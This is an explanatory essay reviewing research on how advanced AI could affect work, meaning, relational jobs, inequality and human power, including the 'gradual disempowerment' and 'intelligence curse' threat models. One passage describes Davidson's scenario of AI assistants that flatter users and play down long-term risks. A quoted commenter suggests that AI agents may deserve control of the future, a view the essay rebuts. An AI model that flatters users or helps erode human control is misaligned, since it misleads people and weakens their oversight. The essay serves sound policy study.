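Higher incomes alone probably wouldn't make up for lost meaning. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson finds a correlation of about 0.8 between a country's average life satisfaction and the logarithm of its income per person. Each doubling of income therefore goes with roughly the same gain in satisfaction, so moving from £10,000 to £20,000 a year adds about as much as moving from £50,000 to £100,000. Keynes's eightfold rise would be three doublings. The pattern also implies that the same total income produces more satisfaction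 if people share it more equally.

As Frey pointed out, meaning doesn't rise with income in this way. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, those in poor countries were more likely to say yes. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this relationship disappeared once they accounted for religion, so wealth itself may do little harm to meaning. In 2024, Japan's government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, or sense of purpose in life, from 0 to 10. Richer people gave slightly higher ratings, but the ratings were much more strongly related to volunteering and community involvement. It's unclear whether volunteering gives people a sense of purpose or people with a strong sense of purpose are more likely to volunteer.

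Stevenson suggests that money improves comfort and pleasure, while meaning depends more on relationships, which pursuing income can crowd out. If so, a shorter working week could help as long as people used the time to see each other, but they might not. Average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the decline came before the pandemic.

She also describes an earlier case in which machines took over work in the home. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much hard labour, but at first standards of cleanliness rose and the hours stayed long. American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965. Much of it seemed pointless to them by then, and Betty Friedan had called their unhappiness the "problem that has no name" in 1963. These women resembled the wives Keynes had worried about a generation earlier. Friedan urged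 them to find new roles in education, public life and creative work as well as employment.

This history partly supports the case for life without paid work, since people did build new identities after machines took over their tasks. But for many women, the new identity came from a job. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. Germaine Greer warned feminists against replacing one narrow measure of worth, a spotless house, with another, a successful career. Stevenson similarly wants societies to give more recognition to unpaid roles such as carer, coach and neighbour, though the housewives' experience suggests that this can take decades.

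### Cowen's exhausting future

Cowen thinks that for a long time people will have too much meaning in their lives. He expects powerful AI to force them to rebuild nearly every institution, from charities and film studios to governments, with stakes so high that they will be "drenched in meaning" and tired out by it. He expects this to take more than a year or two because institutions change slowly; the United States needed about forty years to make good use of electricity. He does not expect mass unemployment. He thinks young people will work harder to avoid falling behind, and the extra leisure will come later in life.

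Cowen therefore only partly supports Danaher's position, since he expects much of the meaning in people's lives to come from jobs, such as collecting data for AI systems and running experiments. Some other sources of meaning he predicts don't require a wage. He expects people to put more effort into meeting face to face and into their appearance and charisma, and a small minority to write their own sacred texts with AI. He also expects people to argue about which institutions have legitimate authority, and doubts they will leave those arguments to AI even if AI argues better. Politics could make citizens feel needed, but only if they still had some influence over the outcome.

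He relies mostly on historical analogies and his own experience as a well-known economist who says AI has made him busier. One of his examples suggests that others could be less fortunate. He says a think tank was advertising for one person who could use AI agents to do the work of a whole institute. That person might well find the job full of meaning, but the staff of the old institute would have no part in the rebuilding.

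### People whom work has already shaped

Scripter grants that life outside work offers plenty of meaning but doubts that everyone can reach it. People build their identities over many years, and an activity that means a great deal to one person may mean nothing to another. Suppose that self-driving lorries suddenly replace long-haul truckers. A man who has thought of himself as a trucker for thirty years can't simply decide to care as much about pottery. He may also lack the training to enjoy it, and he lives among people who still judge one another by their jobs. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem and expects it to be worst when the loss is sudden (a "meaning whack") and when a whole kind of role disappears (a "meaning wipe"), because the trucker then has neither time to adjust nor a similar job to move to.

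The objection is convincing for people in the trucker's position, but it doesn't show that paid work is special. As Scripter recognises, the trucker would suffer much the same loss if an employer retrained him as a hospital porter. Scripter also confines the argument to the transition, accepting that generations who have never known work may have nothing to mourn. Even during the transition, people's identities can change, and retirees are an obvious test of how well people manage this. But one of Keynes's main reasons for optimism was that he expected gradual change, and that reason disappears if AI agents take over most work within a decade.

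*What Will We Do?* makes a more general objection, rejecting games and three other popular ideas about how people would spend their time. It argues that not everyone will become an artist, because more than half of American adults do something artistic but only 2% centre their lives on it. It also argues that most people won't take up a contemplative life, since only 48.5% of Americans read a book for pleasure in 2022, down from 61% in 1992. The essay rates care more highly, but argues that people who take it up because they have nothing else to do will burn out, and that people already sometimes judge chatbots' responses to be more empathetic than human ones.

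Most people in the figures on art and reading have jobs or studies, so the figures are weak evidence of what the same people would do with forty more free hours a week. The essay also cites a study of nearly 675,000 Brazilian university applicants, in which those choosing artistic careers gave personal taste and fulfilment as reasons far more often than external rewards. It takes this as a sign that free time can't create artistic drive. But people who mainly wanted money would have applied for something else, so the result doesn't show how many others might come to enjoy painting.

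An obvious reply is that no single activity has to suit everyone. One person could sing and look after her grandchildren, and another could restore motorbikes. *What Will We Do?* answers that people have to learn to love such things when they are young, and that it is largely too late for today's adults. Its main evidence is that attitudes formed by late adolescence explain a third of the variation in how much adults read forty years later. That is a strong effect over such a long period, but two thirds of the variation remains unexplained, so the finding doesn't prove that adults can't change.

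The essay recommends institutions that train children in demanding pursuits, such as choirs and craft guilds. One commenter replied that schools already attempt much of this and asked, "What if I don't want to be excellent?" Someone who is happy gardening badly and chatting with neighbors doesn't need a guild. The essay's writer, who runs such an educational institute, also commented, conceding that good mentors are scarce and that cash payments are far easier to expand. Danaher's life of games depends less on experts, because many people learn a sport or a craft from friends who are only slightly better at it.

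## The case that people will go on working for one another

Danaher, Bostrom and the defenders of paid work all start from a future in which most people have lost their jobs. Some economists doubt that this will happen, even if machines can do everything people can. Customers may insist on dealing with a person, and some jobs may be too unimportant for anyone to spend computing power on them.

### Why spending could shift to human work

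Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, thinks people will go on working for one another because customers will insist on it. *What will be scarce?* begins with Starbucks, which spent several years automating its coffee shops and then decided this was a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas per shop, and its chief executive says touches such as handwritten notes on cups have persuaded customers to stay. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined the "relational sector" as the goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. He includes the work of nurses, teachers, childminders, fitness instructors and hotel staff as well as artists and tailors.

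Imas bases his argument on what happened to farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Americans eat more than they did then, but food became so cheap that it takes a smaller share of their income, and workers moved into factories and later into services. Imas cites research that attributes about a quarter of such shifts to changes in relative prices and over 75% to rising incomes, which lead people to want different things and not just more of the same.

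Suppose a household spends £3,000 a month, £2,400 of it on things machines can make and £600 on human services such as childcare and haircuts. AI then cuts the price of the machine-made things by three quarters, so the same basket costs £600. The household buys twice as much of everything in the basket, for £1,200, and has £1,800 left for human services, which rise from 20% to 60% of its spending. Even if childminders and hairdressers now charge double, the household can buy 50% more of their time than before.

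The example assumes that the household still has £3,000. If its earners have lost their jobs and nobody has replaced their wages, cheap goods won't help the childminder. Imas confines the argument to rich countries and worries about poorer countries that depend on making commodities for export.

Imas also needs to explain why people would not tire of human services. He draws on the philosopher René Girard's idea that people want things because others want them, and especially when others can't have them. In experiments that Imas ran with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some participants, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. In his later work with Graelin Mandel, a human-made art print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy, while an AI-generated print gained only 21%. *A world without work?* (Alfano and Maffettone, 2025)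 likewise argues that demand for labour need not fall as long as people care about their social standing. If a machine could give everyone perfect designer shoes, the shoes would no longer impress anyone, but having another person's time still might.

Exclusivity is an odd basis for mass employment, though. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in fields such as education, care and hospitality, and a primary-school teacher with thirty pupils isn't selling anything exclusive. His evidence for these jobs is mainly household spending. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But a good lesson currently usually requires a teacher, so their spending doesn't show whether they want the teacher or just the lesson.

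### New goods and limited time

The economist Philip Trammell thinks Imas's mechanism is possible but will probably lose out to invention. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which Trammell wrote, describes people's well-being with formulas of this kind:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods a person has, L is the quantity of human work she buys, and u is her well-being. N is the most well-being that any quantity of machine-made goods could give her. The price of each thing reflects the benefit of one more unit, which is e^(−K/N) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Her spending on each is its price times its quantity. In the table, L stays at 1 because human time is limited, and K and N both start at 1.

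| Machine-made goods (K) | Share spent on human work if nobody invents new goods (N stays at 1) | Share spent on human work if new goods keep pace (N rises with K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |

In the middle column, people have so much of the existing goods that they would rather go to a concert than buy more. In the last column, inventors keep creating new goods that people want. Trammell thinks history looks more like the last column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and today wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6% of GDP.

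Human services also take up the customer's time, and people don't get more time as they get richer. Someone who would enjoy a play may turn down a free ticket because she would enjoy a film more. If machines provide much better ways to spend an evening, human performers could lose their audience even when admission is free.

Imas replies that he is predicting only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's share of national income will hold up. As evidence, he points to billionaires, who could buy anything and still spend heavily on handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers in a comment under the essay that this is like predicting the budget of a modern American on $40,000 from that of a rich man in medieval England, who could not buy most of what the American buys. This is a good objection to using today's rich as a guide to the distant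 future, but it is weaker for the next decade or two, when many of the goods on sale will be familiar.

### Jobs that are not worth automating

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo gives a different reason why jobs might survive. He assumes that AI can do all work, including physical work, but that computing power is limited at any given time. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy, logistics and science. He calls the rest "supplementary" and suggests it may include hospitality, design, the arts and customer support. In his model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

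Lichtenberg (2026) brought the argument to Fortune readers in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, a headline that overstates the certainty of Restrepo's paper. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and in his model, machines would do some of every job if all work turned out to be bottleneck work.

The same reasoning limits pay. Suppose the computing power needed to replace a waiter would earn £2,000 a month in its next best use. A restaurant won't pay him more than that, because a machine would then be cheaper. This limit doesn't rise just because the economy grows.

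Restrepo derives a ceiling on labour's share of national income:

labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

In Restrepo's model, the most that workers can get of national income depends on how the economy's total computing power compares with the computing power it would take to reproduce everything people can do. If the two are equal, workers get at most 50%. If total computing power is nine times as large, they get at most 10%, and if it is 99 times as large, they get at most 1%. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit, so workers' share tends to zero. Wages don't have to fall for this to happen, because income from computers can grow while wages stay the same.

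Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up on their own without AI and produce what they used to. Workers in particular occupations could still suffer large losses, and Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the group would have to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources. In their reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that his starting point is an economy with no automation. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one.

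Restrepo and Imas disagree about the human touch. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up for its absence, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it wasn't human. Thompson and colleagues give the opposite example of athletes, whom spectators pay to watch struggle. Many jobs combine tasks where only the result matters with tasks where people value the human presence. A patient wants the right dose from a nurse and may also want her company, and a hospital could automate the dosing and decide that it can't afford the company.

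### Whether people prefer humans

People say they prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, but their answers did not commit them to paying more.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested the preference for human work with real money. They asked 296 members of the public and 180 creative professionals to design small computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and had an AI design other games by itself. Buyers then stated how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's games. The professionals' games also did worse than the AI's.

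Telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference to how much more they offered for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones. Across the studies, the gap was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human-designed games either. The AI's games drew higher offers even though the AI had only one attempt at each game and couldn't test the result.

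This is strong evidence against relying on "made by humans" labels to protect jobs in cheap digital goods, but weaker evidence about nursing or teaching. The human designers had also used AI to write their code, so the human contribution was fairly small, and the buyers never got to know them. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity between maker and buyer might make a difference, and it is much of what a regular childminder offers.

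Art buyers may care more about the maker. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews several experiments in which people liked a picture less after being told that AI had made it. The paper's own study uses a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The median score was only 60%. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and this was true of AI-generated favourites too. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite. So people can value human art and still fail to recognise it, and a painter benefits from their preference only if they know her or trust a label saying that her work is human-made.

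Emotional support is closer to the care jobs that Imas has in mind. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people first said whether they would prefer a person or an AI as a partner for talking about something emotional in their lives. The researchers then picked the partner at random, and the two exchanged text messages for five minutes. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever their original preference. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI about personal topics shifted preferences away from humans.

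The human listeners in the experiments were strangers typing messages, and a friend or a trained therapist would probably have done better. The change in preferences is still a problem for Imas, who treats the desire for human involvement as basic to human nature. If a month of conversations can weaken that desire, demand for human carers could fall as people get used to AI carers.

### Who would be hired, and who would be respected

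In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Collier fears that Imas is right. If machines know everything, she argues, people will get jobs through their connections. She describes three groups who drew their standing more from relationships than from work. Courtiers at Versailles filled their days with intrigue, and the duc de Saint-Simon spent years litigating matters such as who could wear ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. Wealthy women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s raised money for hospitals and orchestras, and one admitted that the "illusion of being useful" was what satisfied her. Working-class Italian Americans in the West End of Boston in the 1950s had warm, close circles of relatives and friends, but they bullied boys who did too well at school and distrusted leaders so much that they failed to organise against the demolition of their neighbourhood.

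When dignity depends on belonging to a group, members start to police who belongs and how they behave. Collier thinks modern jobs free people from this policing by letting them earn respect for what they do instead of who they know.

None of the three groups in her examples made a living from the kind of work Imas describes. The West Enders had ordinary manual jobs, and the courtiers inherited a rigid system of rank. Nurses and teachers get their jobs partly through qualifications, which people without connections can earn. But qualifications would count for less if a machine knew more medicine than any nurse. A hospital might then choose nurses for their warmth, which is harder to assess fairly than their knowledge of pharmacology and leaves more room for favouritism. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, compares the worst case to "Nosedive", a television drama in which everybody competes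 in a single ranking, but doubts that human work has to produce only one. A man who is too gruff to be a good waiter might still be much admired as a mountain guide.

Relational work would supply most of Jahoda's latent functions. A childminder has fixed hours, and parents set her tasks and notice if she doesn't turn up. She has plenty of social contact, though she may have no colleagues if she works alone. Relational work is less certain to provide collective purpose. In the UK skills survey, sales staff found their work less meaningful than care workers did, though both deal with people all day, so contact alone isn't enough. A chef whose employer values him mainly as a status symbol may also find it hard to feel useful.

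Restrepo thinks people would find less purpose in any job, because the economy would no longer need human workers. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in the future he describes, "we would not be missed." Yet when one hairdresser retires today, her customers miss her even though the economy suffers no visible damage. People's sense of being useful probably depends more on the people they serve than on their effect on GDP, though being dispensable to the economy could matter a great deal for workers' bargaining power.

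Whether pleasing customers brings status depends on how the customers behave and how they make their living. Collier cites Studs Terkel's interviews with workers in 1970s Chicago, who had mixed feelings about repetitive tasks but hated being spied on or talked down to. A therapist's clients usually respect her judgement, while a waiter may have to smile at someone who insults him. Collier also quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that American servants did not feel degraded by working for wages, since everyone around them worked and even the president drew a salary. That equality would disappear if customers lived on income from computers while the people serving them still worked for wages.

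### High employment with a low share of income

If Imas or Restrepo is right, most adults could have jobs even though wages made up only a small part of national income. Those who expect work to disappear do not predict this combination. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60, and AI raises output to 2,000. If a tenth of the new total went to people doing relational work, workers would receive 200, more than three times as much as before, although their share had fallen from 60% to 10%. In Restrepo's model, they might still receive only a little more than 60, or about 3%, and that share would keep shrinking.

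Employment figures would look healthy in both cases, so they would be a poor guide to how the economy had changed. The two accounts differ on which jobs would last. By Restrepo's reasoning, a call centre could keep its staff as long as they cost less than the computing power, even if customers would be happy to see it automated. Imas expects jobs to last only where customers care that a person is doing the work. His case would be much weaker if employers cut jobs in care and teaching as soon as machines became good at them.

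Both also leave most income with the owners of computers, land and other property. Work for Imas's childminder would then depend on how widely that income was spread, because a few thousand very rich families would hire only a limited number of childminders. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Either policy would give ordinary households money to spend on one another's work, but it would also let people stop working.

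## The case that the greater loss is power

A waiter in Restrepo's future economy might enjoy his job and have regular customers who would miss him. But if every waiter in the city went on strike for higher pay, restaurant owners could buy more computing power and reopen with machines. The waiters would still have a sense of purpose, but they would have no leverage. Some researchers think this loss would do more damage than losing anything on Jahoda's list, because people who can't make institutions respond to them may not keep their other benefits for long.

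### How institutions could stop needing people

The best-known version of this argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation these systems depend on. Its starting point is that large institutions serve people partly because of good intentions and partly because they need things that people can refuse to give. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials, soldiers and enough public consent to govern without constant force.

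AI could supply substitutes for most of these, as the examples in the table illustrate.

| System | What it needs from people now | What could replace it | What people could no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour and spending | AI workers, and companies that trade mainly with each other | Win a strike or a boycott |
| Culture | Writers, artists and an audience's attention | AI-generated content, made partly for other AI systems | Stop harmful ideas by declining to spread them |
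| State | Taxes on wages, officials, soldiers and consent | Taxes on AI companies, and automated offices and police | Refuse to carry out an order |

Competition then rewards institutions that use the substitutes. Suppose two insurers have AI agents assess claims, and one insurer also pays a person to check each decision. The checks take a day and rarely change the result, so customers move to the faster company. The slower one has to drop the checks or lose its business, although nobody at either company set out to remove people from decisions.

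Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how this could spread upwards through a large firm. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work better, for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. In their scenario, most firms stop hiring juniors before they fire anyone, and some wait for a recession or a bad quarter to lay off the juniors they still have. Managers lose their jobs next as the AI systems improve. Eventually some boards decide that AI could run the company better than the chief executive, though Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with agents working alone, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people lose control when they use AI assistants.

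Losses in one system also weaken people's influence over the others. Someone without a wage can't donate to a political party or subscribe to a newspaper, so both give more attention to whoever still can. If most of what people read and watch favours faster automation, they may vote for it, and a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to favour it too. Culture could also change in ways that were once self-limiting. A belief that stopped people from working used to impoverish the groups that held it, which kept it from spreading far, but that limit disappears once machines do the work.

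No AI system has to seize power for this to happen, and each step may be legal and even sensible for the person who takes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the argument and describes the result as a state that administers effectively but has no working democratic participation. By then, people would have few means left to reverse the change.

### The intelligence curse

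Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the organisations' power by voting or rebelling. Silicon Valley companies did their programmers' laundry because good programmers were scarce and could leave. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI brought in the money instead, companies and governments would have less reason to provide such benefits. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

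They named it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is weak because those minerals are still in the ground and the country has a long history of war.

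Drago and Laine also cite a more useful comparison, by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to a credible threat of revolt in Oman, which led its rulers to buy support with public services.

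The two governments had similar resource incomes, so a government's source of money doesn't by itself determine how it treats people. But the comparison supports the other half of Drago and Laine's argument, that people whose work brings in no money need another way to pressure their rulers. They doubt that future citizens could copy the Omanis, because AI surveillance could detect a revolt early and armed drones could put it down.

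The curse could also undermine Imas's forecast of a large relational sector. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would want a human teacher, but they doubt that a government would keep funding schools once it no longer needed educated workers. This seems too pessimistic for a democracy, because parents can vote for schools whether or not the treasury profits from them. The argument therefore depends on whether votes would still influence what governments do.

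### Four combinations of purpose and power

Power is the part of agency that affects other people's decisions, such as the ability to make an employer raise pay or a government change a law. Four invented cases show how a person can have both power and purpose, or one without the other.

| | Power | Little power |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | A nurse whose hospital can't run without nurses | A choir leader who lives on a basic income |
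| **Little purpose** | An heir who owns part of a computing company | A man with a small allowance and nothing to do |

A nurse feels useful in her job, and her hospital has to negotiate with her union because a strike would close wards. Her purpose and her power both come from that job, so it is easy to confuse them.

Forty children come to the choir leader's rehearsals every week, and she would score highly on a survey of purpose. Then the council follows the advice of an AI planning system and decides to sell the hall. Residents object and get prompt, courteous replies, but the sale goes ahead. They can't put pressure on the council by withholding labour or taxes, because it depends on neither. Drago and Laine's best case without deliberate reform is a whole country like this, which they compare to a richer, more static and more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well, but people without much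 capital can compete only for status among those they know. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) classes a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people remain prosperous.

The heir can help replace the company's directors or pay for a political campaign, but nobody needs him to do anything. He resembles the idle rich who worried Keynes. A whole electorate could be in his position if it controlled the government, lived on dividends from publicly owned machines and had little to do between elections. Danaher's games or Frey's "meaning infrastructure" might solve most of these voters' problems.

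The man with the allowance has neither purpose nor power. Many people in Marienthal were close to this, though they could hope that an employer would need them again. In the most extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people have so little say in decisions that their position resembles that of "cattle in an industrial farm".

The choir leader's town hasn't necessarily lost power just because its council relies on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, as long as people keep real decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. If the residents could elect a council that overruled the planning system and kept the hall, they would have delegated planning without losing power. But if nobody working for the council could plan without the system, an election might change little.

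### Why restoring purpose might not restore power

A public programme could give the man with the allowance a purpose and greatly improve his life without giving him any power. One such programme is a job guarantee, a public promise of a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one. Nurses can put pressure on a hospital by striking because it needs their work, but a government that provides a job mainly for the worker's benefit saves a wage when he strikes. Relational work offers more leverage, because parents would struggle if childminders went on strike. But the parents might be as powerless as the childminders, and the strike would hardly affect the owners of the data centres.

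Such programmes could also hide the loss of power. Employment and life satisfaction would look healthy, and the choir leader has less reason to protest than a man who is miserable all day. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that, with military AI, people may not detect small reductions in human control until they have already given up authority. Even in that narrow field, researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and it would be harder to recognise in a whole society whose members felt fine.

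Helping people find purpose is still worthwhile, even if the loss of power is greater. A choir or club may also give its members some power, because people who meet every week can organise a campaign more easily than people who stay at home. A programme would give them more power if they controlled its budget. If the money depends on somebody else's goodwill, the programme will end when that goodwill does, so even people who care only about purpose have a reason to care about power.

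### Whether owning capital would be enough

The AI researcher Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their wages and still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. As long as humans had most of the money, they would also decide which films, books and AI companions succeeded.

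Davidson accepts that this would concentrate economic power among a few people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that about a quarter of Americans already have no net wealth, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does nothing to help produce chips or robots.

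Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient could settle at around 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

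People save at different rates. Suppose two people each own £100,000. One spends most of her returns, so her wealth grows by 2% a year, while the other saves more and his grows by 8%. After 36 years she has about £204,000 and he has about £1.6 million. Until now, wages have limited this divergence. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on each hammer fell and workers' wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove that limit. Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

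Even the rich might not keep their position. Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), compares them to the landowning aristocrats of the eighteenth century, who held most of the capital and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocrats were at best a minor force. Their wealth was in farmland, but most of the growth came from factories and railways. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they hardly needed the aristocrats' money. Modern investors have a similar problem, because an index fund mostly tracks established companies and much of the growth may come from new ones.

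Commenters on Millidge's essay replied that many heirs of the British nobility are still very rich. One also pointed out that the aristocrats' workers had interests of their own. If AI systems served their owners faithfully, an owner of 10% of the capital would also have 10% of the workers and inventors, all trying to make him richer. That is a good answer for people who already own a lot, but not for the quarter of Americans who own nothing.

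### Whether votes would be enough

Citizens hold votes far more equally than company shares, and a pensioner's vote counts as much as a nurse's. Norway shows that voters can share in wealth that few of them produce. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

A vote has force only if officials act on the result. A president who wanted to ignore an election has always needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and clerks to go along with it, and some of them could refuse. Drago and Laine point out that an automated army would need fewer people's cooperation. They add that its software could restrict who may give it orders, so they are unsure whether coups would become easier or harder. Voters would have a strong interest in who sets those restrictions. Turnout can stay high, as it did in Marienthal, even when people have largely stopped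 taking part in politics.

### Whether AI could act for citizens

Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that actively represents their political interests. The choir leader's assistant could read the planning documents, find a mistake in the valuation and contact every parent by lunchtime. He also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI really shared people's goals, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and insisting on human control might then be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

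Much depends on whom each system serves. The council's planning system might serve the council faithfully and still ignore the choir. If a national government's AI served the state as an institution, ministers could end up approving decisions they couldn't assess. If it served the president personally, he would no longer need civil servants who might object. The choir leader's own assistant could honestly report that the choir had no case, but it would help only if somebody had to take notice of it.

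Davidson also describes how people might lose control even if no AI wanted power. He imagines about twenty leading AI developers, with hundreds of other companies adapting their models for customers. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and these customers adopt beliefs that justify handing more over to AI. Some people still want honest assistants and can buy them, but these people's share of the world's resources shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

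Still, he guesses that an outcome in which researchers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, but all humans lose power anyway, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they would have strong reasons to demand honest advice and cooperate to protect themselves. For the choir leader, it makes little difference whether a few dozen people control her country or nobody does. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because laws can tax or restrain identifiable owners, but no particular person is responsible if everyone gradually loses power.

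One commenter on Millidge's essay doubted that a peaceful loss of human power would be bad. On this view, advanced AI agents may deserve control of the future as much as human children do. Another commenter jokingly asked for all of the first commenter's possessions, since a change of values would make the loss easier to accept. As the joke suggests, people's contentment would not prove that they had lost nothing important.

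### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson argues that a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. Jedlička also doubts that the decline would be smooth, for sociological reasons. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow the process, and that they treat people as onlookers. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that the skilled professionals whom AI displaces may organise better than earlier workers did.

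He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may absorb job losses more easily than the United States. And people may react to what they expect from AI before it happens, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or uniform.

They are weaker reasons to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios still needed scripts, and a strike by workers nobody needs would put no pressure on employers. Countries that protected human jobs and decision-making might also fall behind those that didn't, unless they all agreed on common rules.

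The timing of reform therefore matters as much as its content. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive before it replaces them, and eventually to give everyone AI systems that they personally control. They also want stronger democratic institutions. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. If income from AI has similar effects, citizens should secure a share of it and a say over it while employers and governments still need them.

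## What unemployment shows: whether the harm comes from lost work, lost income or shame

A guaranteed share of the income from AI would keep people out of poverty, but its effect on their well-being depends on why losing a job harms people today. The harm may come mainly from losing the latent functions of work (Jahoda's model), from lack of money (the agency restriction model) or from stigma (the norm account). Surveys of hundreds of thousands of people give some support to each explanation.

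### What unemployed people lack

To test Jahoda's model, Paul and colleagues pooled 106 studies published between 1980 and 2019, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. Some, with about 48,000 participants in all, compared people with and without jobs. Others, with about 47,000, tested whether people who scored higher on Jahoda's functions had better mental health. The most common questionnaires ask three or six questions about each function.

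The studies used different scales, so Paul and colleagues converted each gap into a common unit called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. If employed people average 60 points for time structure, unemployed people average 50 and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. If scores in both groups also follow a bell curve of the same width, the average employed person would score higher than 69% of unemployed people, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

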